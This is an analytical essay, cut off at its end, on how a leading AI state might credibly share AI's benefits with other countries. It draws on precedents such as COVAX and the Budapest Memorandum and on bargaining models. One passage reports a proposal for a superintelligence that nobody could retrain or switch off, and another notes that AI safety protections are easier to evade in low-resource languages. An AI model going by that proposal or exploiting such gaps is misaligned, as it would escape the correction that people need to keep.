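*International Institutions for Advanced AI* names Gavi, an international vaccine partnership, as one precedent for a body that would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. Gavi also helped run COVAX, the largest recent attempt to share a scarce new technology. It set up COVAX in 2020 with the World Health Organization and CEPI, a funder of vaccine research, to buy COVID-19 vaccines for countries everywhere.

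Under COVAX, members would pool their vaccine orders and receive doses in proportion to population until each could vaccinate a fifth of its people. Donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

COVAX, the international program for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. By then most people in rich countries were fully vaccinated, while only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

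Rich states had bought first. The United States ordered 300 million doses from AstraZeneca in May 2020, before COVAX had bought any. COVAX's rules let its richer members sign their own contracts, and most did. Gavi had raised only about $2.4 billion for the poorer countries by the end of 2020. It had $9.6 billion by June 2021, but COVAX still had to wait behind customers who had ordered a year earlier.

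COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government held back exports, and COVAX lost most of the 90 million doses it had expected in March and April. Deliveries from India did not resume until November. India was one of the countries COVAX was meant to help, but it put its own population first, much as the rich countries had.

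South Africa had a vaccine plant, but that gave it little protection. In 2021 a factory in Gqeberha bottled Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and millions of those doses went to Europe while South Africans waited. The government had signed a contract that stopped it from restricting exports. In May 2021 Malawi burned almost 20,000 expired doses, which had arrived through the African Union less than three weeks before their expiry date.

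By the end of 2023 COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses, and Gavi estimates that they prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries. COVAX achieved a great deal as aid, but it failed as a promise that countries could safely wait their turn, because they needed the doses most in 2021 and many came later.

Recipients responded by trying to depend less on such promises. The African Union arranged to buy 220 million doses directly from Johnson & Johnson, and the World Health Organization backed a centre in Cape Town to develop mRNA vaccines and teach others to make them. After the American cut-off of June 2026, India debated building its own AI for similar reasons.

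### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, part of the then third-largest arsenal in the world, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give the warheads up, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in Budapest on 5 December 1994.

They promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They would ask the UN Security Council to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and would consult one another if a dispute arose about these commitments. The English text uses the word "assurances" because the United States was unwilling to give a guarantee, which would have implied a duty to fight for Ukraine. Russia could also veto any Security Council action.

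Another part of the bargain worked well. In an agreement signed that January, Ukraine promised to send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia promised to send fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations over the same period. Each side could see what it was getting before it gave up much more. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

Ukraine therefore did everything the deal required, but the protection lasted less than 20 years, until Russia seized Crimea in 2014. When Ukraine called for the promised consultations, Russia's foreign minister did not attend. President Putin suggested that Ukraine's recent revolution had created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. In 2022 Russia invaded on a much larger scale and vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but the memorandum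 did not oblige them to do either.

After Ukraine gave up its last warhead, it had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke its word. Ukraine may still have been right to sign, because it couldn't launch the missiles without Moscow's codes, maintaining them would have been very expensive, and keeping them would have lost it Western support when its economy was collapsing. But any country that an AI leader asks to give up its leverage in return for assurances can point to this case as a reason for caution.

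### Nuclear technology, seabed mining and satellites

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons while the other members agreed never to acquire them. In return, Article IV offered "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The article set no amounts or deadlines and did not require any supplier to deliver anything in particular. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has helped many countries treat cancer, improve crops and run reactors, but it depends largely on voluntary contributions for this work.

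In 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear suppliers then formed a group to restrict exports. In 2008 they exempted India, which gained much of the civilian nuclear trade that Article IV of the treaty offers members, without giving up its bombs. Nearly every other country has joined the treaty and stayed without nuclear weapons, but alliances and inspections may explain more of that than Article IV does.

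The IAEA later set up a stock of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan to address members' fear of being cut off. A member can buy from it if its usual supplier stops deliveries for political reasons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also lists this fuel bank among its precedents.

The law of the seabed is the closest parallel to giving countries claims in space. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep ocean floor the common heritage of mankind and created an authority to license mining and share the proceeds. A company that wanted to mine had to identify two sites of similar value, so that the authority could reserve one for poorer countries or for its own mining enterprise. The company also had to offer to sell that enterprise its technology on fair terms.

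The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. In 1994, developing countries accepted a revision that dropped the compulsory sale of technology and gave the largest economy a guaranteed seat on the authority's council. Most rich countries then joined, but the United States, the country best able to ignore the rules, stayed out despite the better terms it had obtained. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, bypassing the authority. Nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so four decades of negotiation had produced no proceeds to share.

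Intelsat, the model for the draft treaty published by Forethought, did much better. When it began in 1964, an American company held 61 percent of it. Agreements signed in 1971 tied each member's ownership to how much it used the satellites, with regular adjustments, and capped any member's votes at 40 percent. As other countries made more calls, they bought more of the system and gained more votes. By the late 1990s the American share had fallen to about a fifth.

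Intelsat's satellites covered the world by July 1969, in time to broadcast the first moon landing. More than 140 countries had joined Intelsat by the time it became a private company in 2001. Most used the shared system instead of launching their own, though the Soviet Union set up a rival system. Poor countries got good connections through Intelsat but owned very little of it, because they had to pay for their shares and made few calls.

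### Seven promises compared

| Promise | What was supposed to make it hold | What arrived | What recipients did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol's fund, 1990 | Set shares for each donor, joint control, linked duties | $3.90 billion paid out by 2025, after early delays | Joined the ban and phased out the chemicals |
| Climate finance, 2009 | A joint political commitment | Target met two years late by the OECD's count, and still unmet by stricter ones | Made climate plans, for several reasons; lost trust |
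| COVAX, 2020 | Pooled orders and donations | Under half the doses planned for 2021 | Looked for their own suppliers and factories |
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Signed assurances and consultation | Protection until 2014 | Gave up every warhead by 1996 |
| Nuclear technology, 1968 | A general duty and voluntary funds | Useful but uneven help | Mostly stayed without nuclear weapons, for several reasons |
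| Seabed minerals, 1982 | An international licensing authority | No mining revenue by April 2025 | Accepted weaker terms in 1994 |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Ownership tied to use, a cap on votes | Worldwide service by 1969 | Mostly used the shared system |

In the two clearest successes, the Montreal fund and Intelsat, each member owed a specified amount. Some governments still paid the Montreal fund late, but everyone could see which ones. When the climate pledge fell $10 billion short in 2021, no country had broken its word, because none had promised a particular amount.

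Both successes also gave recipients some control. Developing countries hold half the seats on the Montreal fund's committee, and Intelsat's cap on votes prevented the United States from deciding everything alone. COVAX's poorer members had no say over the contracts that rich countries signed for themselves. These cases support Cotton-Barratt's view that a plan should share power as well as benefits.

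Those who made the promises also continued to need the recipients' cooperation. China could have gone back to making CFCs at any time, and an American telephone company could not connect a call to Brazil without a ground station there. By contrast, Russia's need for Ukraine's cooperation over the warheads ended in 1996. But continuing need is not enough by itself. Rich countries need India to limit its emissions, and they still paid late.

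COVAX failed mainly because the vaccine was scarcest when people needed it most. Once production caught up, rich countries gave away doses they no longer wanted. Something similar could happen with computing power in a rapid transition. If American companies could profitably use every chip they owned, each chip set aside for South Africa would cost them a great deal. A plan could reduce this danger by giving other countries ownership of particular data centres in advance. South Africa's experience with the plant in Gqeberha suggests that these countries should also keep the right to use what the centres produce.

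The amount of money may matter as much as any of these rules. The Montreal fund has paid out an average of about $110 million a year, a small expense for rich countries. The climate finance reported for 2024 was 35 times what the fund had paid out in its whole history. A plan large enough to reassure a rival country would be about the size of the climate pledge, and nobody has shown that the Montreal rules would work at that scale.

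### How far these cases can guide a plan for AI

Seven cases are too few to show which rule accounted for the different outcomes. The Montreal fund had fixed shares, joint control, a low cost and recipients who could retaliate, so its success doesn't show which of these an AI plan could do without. *International AI Institutions*, a review of possible models for governing AI, covers 35 commonly cited institutions and 24 less familiar ones, and a different selection of cases might have led to different conclusions.

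People also choose such cases knowing how they ended. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is famous because it worked, and the Budapest Memorandum is famous because it failed. A diplomat in 1990 might have expected the protocol's fund to fall short, as other aid promises had, and one in 2005 could reasonably have called the memorandum a success.

The most serious limitation of these precedents is that none of the givers was about to become dominant through what it promised to share. Intelsat comes closest, since in 1964 the United States was the only Western country able to launch communications satellites. But a satellite network is worth more to its owner when more countries join it. Advanced AI could make other countries less valuable to a leading state if it let that state replace the foreign workers, suppliers and customers it now depends on.

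In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing dangerous nuclear work everywhere to an international authority. The United States offered to destroy its own bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over penalties. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two governments never agreed on who should act first, so nobody learned whether the United States would have kept its promise.

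## Why leading states and companies might agree, or refuse

Nobody can force a leading state to share the gains from advanced AI, so it will probably make a serious offer only if it wants something in return. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs because it wanted to prevent anyone else from building them. In 2024 the researcher Michel Justen argued that the US government could make similar trades with the benefits of AI.

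### What a leading state could buy

The United States might want other countries' help in keeping AI safe. A country that follows safety rules gives up whatever its riskiest projects would have earned, and shared benefits could compensate it. For example, an ally might get monitored access to an American model that is not on public sale and, in return, stop people on its territory from spreading AI weapons. Justen cites the precedent of the Marshall Plan, which helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War and also gave the United States stronger allies and better customers.

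The United States might also want time. If its lead is narrow, its companies may feel unable to stop and test a system that worries them. If China accepted the American lead, those companies could slow down. Justen suggests offering rivals specialised AI systems useful mainly for defence, in return for promises to stop some dangerous AI development and not to steal American models. Taiwan and other suppliers could get protection and money in return for secure chip deliveries and tighter export controls on those rivals.

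Invented numbers can illustrate what this time might be worth. Suppose the prize is 100, the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning a race for it, and the winner has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone. Racing is then worth 64 to the United States and 16 to China. If China accepted the American lead and the extra time cut the risk to 5 percent, the United States could promise China almost 33 of the 100 and still do as well as by racing. China would need at least 17 to do better than by racing, so both countries would gain from a deal that promised China a share between those two amounts.

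According to Justen, the United States could limit what a recipient can do with a shared model by offering one that is one to three generations old, restricting its speed, filtering its answers or keeping the power to switch it off. Such an offer might satisfy a country with no advanced AI of its own, but China would be giving up much more if it stopped its most advanced work. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China, and thinks the United States might also have to share power, for example through a veto over how people use the most advanced systems.

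Such trades could also backfire. A country that expects something in return for slowing its AI programme has a reason to speed it up first so that it can demand more. Justen notes that Atoms for Peace, an American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, may have helped nuclear weapons spread. A very generous offer might also convince other governments that AI is worth racing for.

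### What allies could offer or withhold

MacAskill's draft treaty for an international AGI project, published by Forethought, gives the United States further reasons to share. Its partners would pay part of the cost. Foreign researchers would be more willing to join, since they might otherwise hesitate to help one country dominate their own. The partners could also give the United States priority for advanced chips, persuade manufacturers to expand production, and refuse to supply countries such as China and Russia.

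The same partners could make threats. The Netherlands could stop selling the United States the machines that make advanced chips, or sell them to China instead. Other governments could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. They could also build a competitor together, as European countries did with Airbus, partly to prevent an American monopoly on jet airliners. MacAskill also lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The risk of such destabilising responses, which a sharing plan should prevent, may therefore help persuade a leading state to offer one.

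How well either approach works depends on what political leaders expect from AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity did, sharing the cost will appeal strongly to the United States, and the Dutch government is unlikely to wreck a profitable industry to put pressure on Washington. If they expect the economy to double every year, the United States will care less about the cost, but its allies may consider threats they would never make today. MacAskill thinks the first situation is more likely, but that an international project has a better chance in the second.

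MacAskill adds that the threats might not need to be very believable, because the plan requires little of the United States, which would keep control of most decisions. This makes the United States more likely to agree, but it also means the allies gain less.

### Middle powers between Washington and Beijing

Tom Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* sets out a bolder plan for countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence, after which the United States might produce 99 percent of the world's output. Until then, it needs these countries' chips, equipment and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. Davidson wants them to provide these in return for access to the best AI on the same commercial terms as American customers, with comparable access for their armed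 forces.

Access to AI alone might keep other countries prosperous for a long time. AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States, and competition between AI companies could keep the price of AI low. Full automation would make this less likely, though a Japanese firm's factories, for example, would keep much of their value.

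Davidson argues that if the United States refused Britain access to its AI, Britain's only real alternative would be to turn to China. That would require middle powers to be willing to sell China the chips and equipment they now sell to the United States. Less drastically, middle powers could host secure data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies in return for guaranteed access, and use American AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive.

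The next table shows why Davidson wants middle powers to act early. In this hypothetical case, they together control equipment that both sides need, and the US government values every unit of the prize equally. The last two columns give the largest share of its winnings that the United States would promise in order to keep the equipment.

| Stage of the race | US chance with the equipment | If neither side gets it | If China gets it | Most the US would pay to prevent a cut-off | Most it would pay to prevent a switch to China |
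|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a rapid transition | 80% | 50% | 20% | 38% | 75% |
| With the US far ahead | 95% | 90% | 85% | 5% | 11% |

The middle powers' threat to switch to the rival is worth about twice as much as their threat to withhold, because switching would help the rival as well as hurt the United States. Both threats lose most of their value once the United States is far ahead. Any benefits the United States promised would also come due after it had won, when the middle powers had nothing left to withhold. Davidson therefore proposes kill switches that would let the middle powers destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access.

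Davidson proposes that other countries, as a last defence, demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush them. Inspectors would have to check how the developers trained it. They would also have to establish that nobody could later retrain it, switch it off or defeat it with another AI, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. The United States would in effect have to give up political and military power to machines permanently.

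Some of Davidson's readers find the plan too dangerous. One fears that playing the two powers against each other would cause chaos at the worst possible time. Another thinks middle powers should use their influence to get a ban on AGI instead. Davidson also concedes that a world with more strong countries may be more likely to go to war.

I think the threat to switch sides would be hard to carry out. The Netherlands depends on American military protection, and China's promises would be no easier to enforce than American ones. The suppliers would also have to act together, though each would prefer that another supplier face American anger. Quiet bargaining over data centres and access terms is more likely to succeed.

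Malawi has nothing to withhold, so it would need somebody to bargain for it. Wiaterek and Snoeij ask whether India could negotiate on behalf of poorer countries, since in 2025 it was the largest open market for the big technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. But India would have to use some of its own bargaining power for those countries instead of for itself.

### What companies would gain

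AI companies already want foreign customers, so they have little reason to object if somebody pays them to serve more. If a government paid for cheap access for Malawi, an American company would also gain future customers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a similar argument that leading states may favour sharing because it could increase their share of the world market. Davidson thinks data centres abroad would also strengthen companies' position in disputes with the US government, such as Anthropic's over the use of its models for surveillance.

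Companies have much less to gain from giving away profits, votes or the weights of their best models. The best time to ask a company for a share of its profits is before it expects to earn them, as the arithmetic of the Windfall Clause showed.

A credible American offer would probably need both the government and the companies to sign, because neither can easily promise enough alone. Justen notes that if the profits stay with the companies, the government may have little to share except tax revenue. And a company can't guarantee foreigners access to a model that the government may order it to switch off.

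### Why a leader might refuse

Foreigners don't vote in American elections. A member of Congress who supports sharing the gains from AI with Malawi has to explain to voters why the money isn't going to them, and an opponent can promise to spend it at home. In 2025 the US government closed its main foreign aid agency, USAID, though aid was a very small part of the federal budget. A plan to give away a large part of the gains from AI would face much more opposition.

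The government might also fear strengthening its rivals. A country that received American chips could resell or rent them to a Chinese company, and a friendly recipient might have a hostile government ten years later. These fears are reasonable, and they are a stronger objection to sharing chips and advanced models than to paying for medicines or power lines.

Confidence could be a bigger obstacle than either, because a leader who thinks defeat and disaster are unlikely has little reason to give anything up to avoid them. In the example of buying time, suppose the US president believes that the United States has a 99 percent chance of winning, that racing carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and that slowing down would halve that risk. The president would then give China at most 2 of the 100. If China still thought its own chance of winning was 20 percent, it would want about 20, so no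 split would be acceptable to both.

Some officials also object to giving other countries a say. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. A government with this view might still sell AI abroad or give some away, but it is unlikely to accept a foreign veto.

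A leading state could also try to get safety commitments without sharing benefits in return. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an international body that would certify countries with adequate AI rules. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, making it expensive to stay outside. This would cost a leading state less than sharing and might work well on countries that need its products. It would put less pressure on China, which makes its own AI, and would give other countries another reason to make their own.

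### When help creates dependence

Recipients may also have reasons to refuse. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that what a powerful country calls sharing may leave others dependent on that country. They point out that poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for medical research in rich countries but have usually not received a fair share of the resulting products, including those for use in pandemics.

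They compare AI benefit sharing to foreign aid, which powerful countries have long used to win influence, but think AI could affect the world order more. A government that dislikes the conditions on American or Chinese aid can often ask Norway or Japan instead, but it has far fewer alternative suppliers of advanced AI models. Plans that the United States designs to preserve its own dominance could therefore concentrate power further. This criticism applies to much of Justen's proposal.

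Malawi would still probably be better off with a useful model it might lose than with no model at all. The danger grows if Malawi gives up the skills it would need without the model. A hospital that uses foreign AI to check its doctors' work could manage if it lost access, but not if it had stopped training doctors. Dependence is also less worrying when the provider depends on the country too. OpenAI's revenue depends partly on India's many users but hardly at all on Malawi's, so the same contract would leave Malawi more exposed.

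Access to AI may also do less good than the provider claims. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel's brief finds that AI performs substantially worse in many languages that are scarce in its training data, and that users can get around its safety protections more easily in some of them. It recommends tests developed with native speakers. A government that could run such tests would know whether an AI medical adviser, for example, worked well in local languages.

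### What the United Nations is offering

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Many governments raised unequal access to AI. The UN's main response is a proposed Global Fund for AI, which the UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes in detail.

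The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no capacity to those that build advanced models. The fund would concentrate on the lowest tier and help each country acquire a minimum of computing power, data, skills and models, along with a national AI strategy, which 84 percent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and try to move a group of countries up one tier within two to four years. Recipients, donors and UN agencies would sit on its steering committee.

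If the fund raised $3 billion and divided it equally among the 92 countries that the UN considers especially vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. For Malawi, that would be about $1.50 per person. The money could pay for training and a small computing centre but would hardly change the country's position in a rapid transition.

All contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is that large technology companies donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of these transactions.

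Vaccine bonds offer a more promising model. Donor governments made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sold bonds to investors against those pledges, and Gavi got the money immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. It also solves part of the commitment problem, because recipients get the money before donors can change their minds, and a donor that later refused to pay would be breaking a promise to investors. However, the method still depends on donors making the pledges at a time when they look affordable to keep.

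UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He was still preparing recommendations for the fund in July, nearly two years after a UN advisory body first proposed it (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training and research centres for a related UN network.

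In November a summit in Barbados called for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Participants suggested that governments, companies and charities set up shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who will leave office at the end of December, called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

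Smaller projects are further along. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting their AI 10 Billion initiative in five countries. Another UN project is helping governments test an alternative to the large cloud companies for public services, according to Sabin (2026) in *UN agency and DFINITY launch sovereign AI pilots for governments*.

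The UN's fund would be closer to a gift than the other programmes on offer, because it would favour the countries that can give the least in return. It is also the programme least certain to receive any money.

### What China and the United States are offering

China offers training, cooperation and membership of a new organisation. In a 2024 action plan, its government promised ten AI workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the organisation began work in July 2026 with 29 signatories. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai that month.

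Workshops and open models benefit the people who use them, but the Chinese government runs the programme mostly to gain influence. The programme presents China as the power that includes developing countries, and engineers who have trained on Chinese systems will probably recommend them later. The help still has value, since Malawi could keep using an open Chinese model even after a quarrel with Beijing.

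The United States mainly offers to sell AI technology to other countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the government can support selected proposals with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. The programme is therefore a subsidised sale and a bid for influence. It may suit South Africa, which could pay for some of a package, better than Malawi, which would struggle to do so even with a loan.

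Washington is also tightening the conditions on its chips. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A South African data centre that wanted American chips would have to consider whether renting them to a Chinese customer was worth the licensing burden. The exports programme rewards countries for choosing American technology, and the new rule makes it harder for them to do business with both the United States and China.

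None of these programmes offers other countries a share of the profits from advanced AI or a say in how companies develop it. They could help with the ordinary spread of AI over the next few years, but they would do little to protect a country that falls far behind in a rapid transition.

### What an offer to China would need

A plan that satisfies allies and poor countries could make China more afraid. Justen would reward allies partly for tightening export controls on US rivals. Under MacAskill's proposal, the founding members could exclude China from all AI-related trade, and even if China joined, it could not control the project. Davidson wants middle powers to help the United States beat China, as long as the United States treats them well. China could see all three proposals as attempts to keep it weak.

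Money would do little to reduce that fear. Suppose Chinese leaders value their country's survival as an independent power at 100 and think it has a 50 percent chance of surviving an American victory in AI. Sabotage would raise the chance to 70 percent, but its drawbacks would subtract 5, making it worth 65, compared with 50 for doing nothing. A payment worth 10 would raise the value of restraint only to 60, so they would still choose sabotage. An assurance that raised the chance of survival to 66 percent would be enough without any payment. If the assurance raised it only to 60 percent, adding the payment would make restraint worth 70, which would also be enough.

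An offer to China would therefore have to begin with security. The United States could promise not to use AI to disarm China's nuclear forces or overthrow its government, and China could make the same promises in return. Such promises are hard to verify, so China would also need some protection that didn't depend on American honesty. Justen suggests China could at first halt its most advanced AI work without dismantling the programme. If the United States broke the agreement, China could start again, though it might not catch up if the transition to advanced AI were rapid.

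China would probably also want more computing power. Justen suggests sharing chips under conditions that allow a country to run existing models but not train new ones. This would give Chinese hospitals and factories much of the benefit of advanced AI while doing less to help China overtake the United States. Engineers would first have to make such limits hard to evade, and China would have to accept foreign controls on chips it relied on.

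The United States would not accept a Chinese veto over everything American companies did. China might settle for a veto over a few especially threatening uses of AI, such as weapons that could destroy its nuclear forces, if the United States got the same right. Equal terms would also be easier for Chinese leaders to defend at home than a payment for accepting second place.

The two governments are still far from discussing anything like this. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* reports that the new Board of Trade that followed appeared not to cover advanced chips, AI, military technology or export controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* argues that Beijing wanted to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. A government that expects to become stronger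 may prefer a delay to a large settlement.

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed at a second summit in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. They also created a regular dialogue, which both governments said would cover the "risks and benefits" of AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), so benefit sharing could at least come up there. The incident channel might stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it gives China no benefit that it would lose by attacking. The new chip rule took effect less than two months after the summit.

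Either side may also misread the other's offer. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American request for AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. If Chinese leaders believed that, they might take a generous proposal as a sign of weakness and wait for a better one. American leaders could make the same mistake about a Chinese offer to pause.

Russia would need a different offer. It has a huge nuclear arsenal but no leading AI industry to pause, so it could mainly promise to refrain from theft, sabotage and war. Paying it to do so would look like giving in to blackmail. Mutual limits on missile defences and on attacks against nuclear forces would be easier to justify, because they would protect the United States as well.

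## How a plan could be communicated

A plan can reassure a government only if the government knows about it. In the province example, B can get 40 a year by attacking before A grows stronger. If A has decided to give B 50 a year but tells nobody, B will still attack.

B also has to believe the offer. If A later breaks its promise, B gets only 15 a year, so B prefers peace only if it is more than 71 percent sure that A will pay.

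Even an offer that both sides trust can fail if each fears the other will attack first. Suppose peace under the plan is worth 60 to each of two countries, A and B. Whoever attacks first wins 65 percent of the time, so a surprise attack is worth 55 to the attacker and leaves the victim with 25. If both attack at once, each gets 40. Both prefer peace, but B does better by holding back only if the chance that A will also hold back is above 75 percent. If B suspects that A doubts the plan, or that A thinks B doubts it, B may attack. The plan therefore has to become *common knowledge*, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

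### Signals that a liar would avoid

Any leader can promise to share, so other governments look for signs that a dishonest leader would be less willing to give. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can *sink costs* by paying for something in advance, as when they mobilise troops. They can also *tie their hands* by creating a penalty they will suffer at home if they don't follow through.

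The United States would sink costs if it built a data centre near Pretoria and handed it over before asking for anything. A president would tie their own hands by promising on television that South African hospitals could use American models for ten years, because cutting off access later would be embarrassing. Voters may punish a president for backing down from a threat, but the embarrassment of cancelling a gift to foreigners might be slight, because some voters would applaud it.

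Financial losses at home might be a stronger deterrent. According to *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, leaders can reveal their intentions just by announcing that they will cooperate, if businesses then make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. If a president promised South Africa ten years of chip deliveries, American suppliers might build factories. A president who made the promise but planned to break it would cause those suppliers to lose money. This would work less well in a rapid transition, when businesses would have little time to adjust and the winner could easily afford to compensate them.

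Spending money in advance is a poor test of honesty when the country making the promise will soon be much stronger. War now would be worth 400 to A over ten years. If B believes A's promise of an even split, an honest A gets 500, so it would spend up to 100 to convince B. A dishonest A would share for one year and then keep 85 a year, for a total of 815, so it would spend up to 415. A gift that costs A 80 therefore shows that A values being believed, but not that A is honest, since a dishonest A would value being believed even more.

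Some expensive gestures also strengthen the state that makes them. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and improves the chance of winning a war. Leaders sometimes bluff in a model that includes both effects, but not in models with only one kind of signal. Data centres that the United States built at home "to serve the world" would be like a mobilisation, since they would be expensive but would also help it win the AI race.

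In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A good signal is therefore one that would hurt an untrustworthy state more than a trustworthy one.

Suppose A lets B's inspectors check that its AI systems are not searching for B's nuclear submarines. An honest A might lose 50 because some unrelated secrets leak. A dishonest A that was preparing to disarm B might lose 450, because the inspectors would ruin its plan. Being believed is worth 100 to the honest A and 415 to the dishonest A, so the honest A would gain by inviting the inspectors and the dishonest A would lose.

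*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade West Germany would have needed those tanks much more than one that only wanted to defend itself.

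If a government considers gestures towards a rival too risky, it can start with domestic measures, whose results depend less on how the rival responds. For example, Congress could forbid the US armed forces to use AI to plan a first strike on another country's nuclear weapons. China would still want evidence that the armed forces were obeying.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) report that there is little empirical work on reassurance between states. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, they tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is encouraging, but players in a laboratory know the rules of the game. Chinese officials would have to work out what the United States wanted, and their country could lose its independence if they were wrong. The experiments also can't show whether foreign officials or voters would believe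 a promise about AI.

### Who should speak, and to whom

A company can describe its own products and sign contracts to supply them. But a US company such as OpenAI can't promise that the US government will let it serve customers in South Africa or any other foreign country, as Anthropic's foreign users discovered in June 2026. A president can order officials to approve chip exports, but Congress controls the budget and the next president can reverse the order.

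A treaty body would speak for several governments at once. The draft paper *International Institutions: Weak Commitments and Costly Signals* (Martin, 2010) identifies two ways such bodies might influence states. They can create commitments, and joining them can be a costly signal. A treaty on sharing AI would do both, though the commitment would be fairly weak because the United States could leave later. Ratifying the treaty would take two-thirds of the Senate, so a president who won that vote would have shown that support went beyond one party.

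The message also has to reach different people within each country. Leaders decide whether to attack, so they need to know what they would lose by doing so. Their military advisers usually prepare for the worst and pay more attention to what a rival could do than to what it promises, so they would learn more from inspections and technical data than from a speech. Cotton-Barratt suggests in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that AI systems might eventually serve as arms inspectors, confirming a few important facts without exposing other secrets, though both sides would first have to trust the inspecting system.

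Public opinion matters because a leader may reject a good deal that looks humiliating. When President Trump visited the Philippines in November 2026, people protested in Manila amid anger over an AI pact, according to The Irish Times' *Trump arrives to protests in the Philippines* (2026). Trump was seeking support for Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains for the United States and its allies. That offer differs from a share of the profits, and the protesters may have had other grievances. But if an AI pact can anger people in a US ally, an American offer could be even harder to sell in China.

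A government can't keep its messages to these audiences separate. If the president told American voters that the plan would keep China in second place, Chinese officials would hear it too, and would probably take it more seriously than a friendlier version the president gave them in private.

### How much to say, where and when

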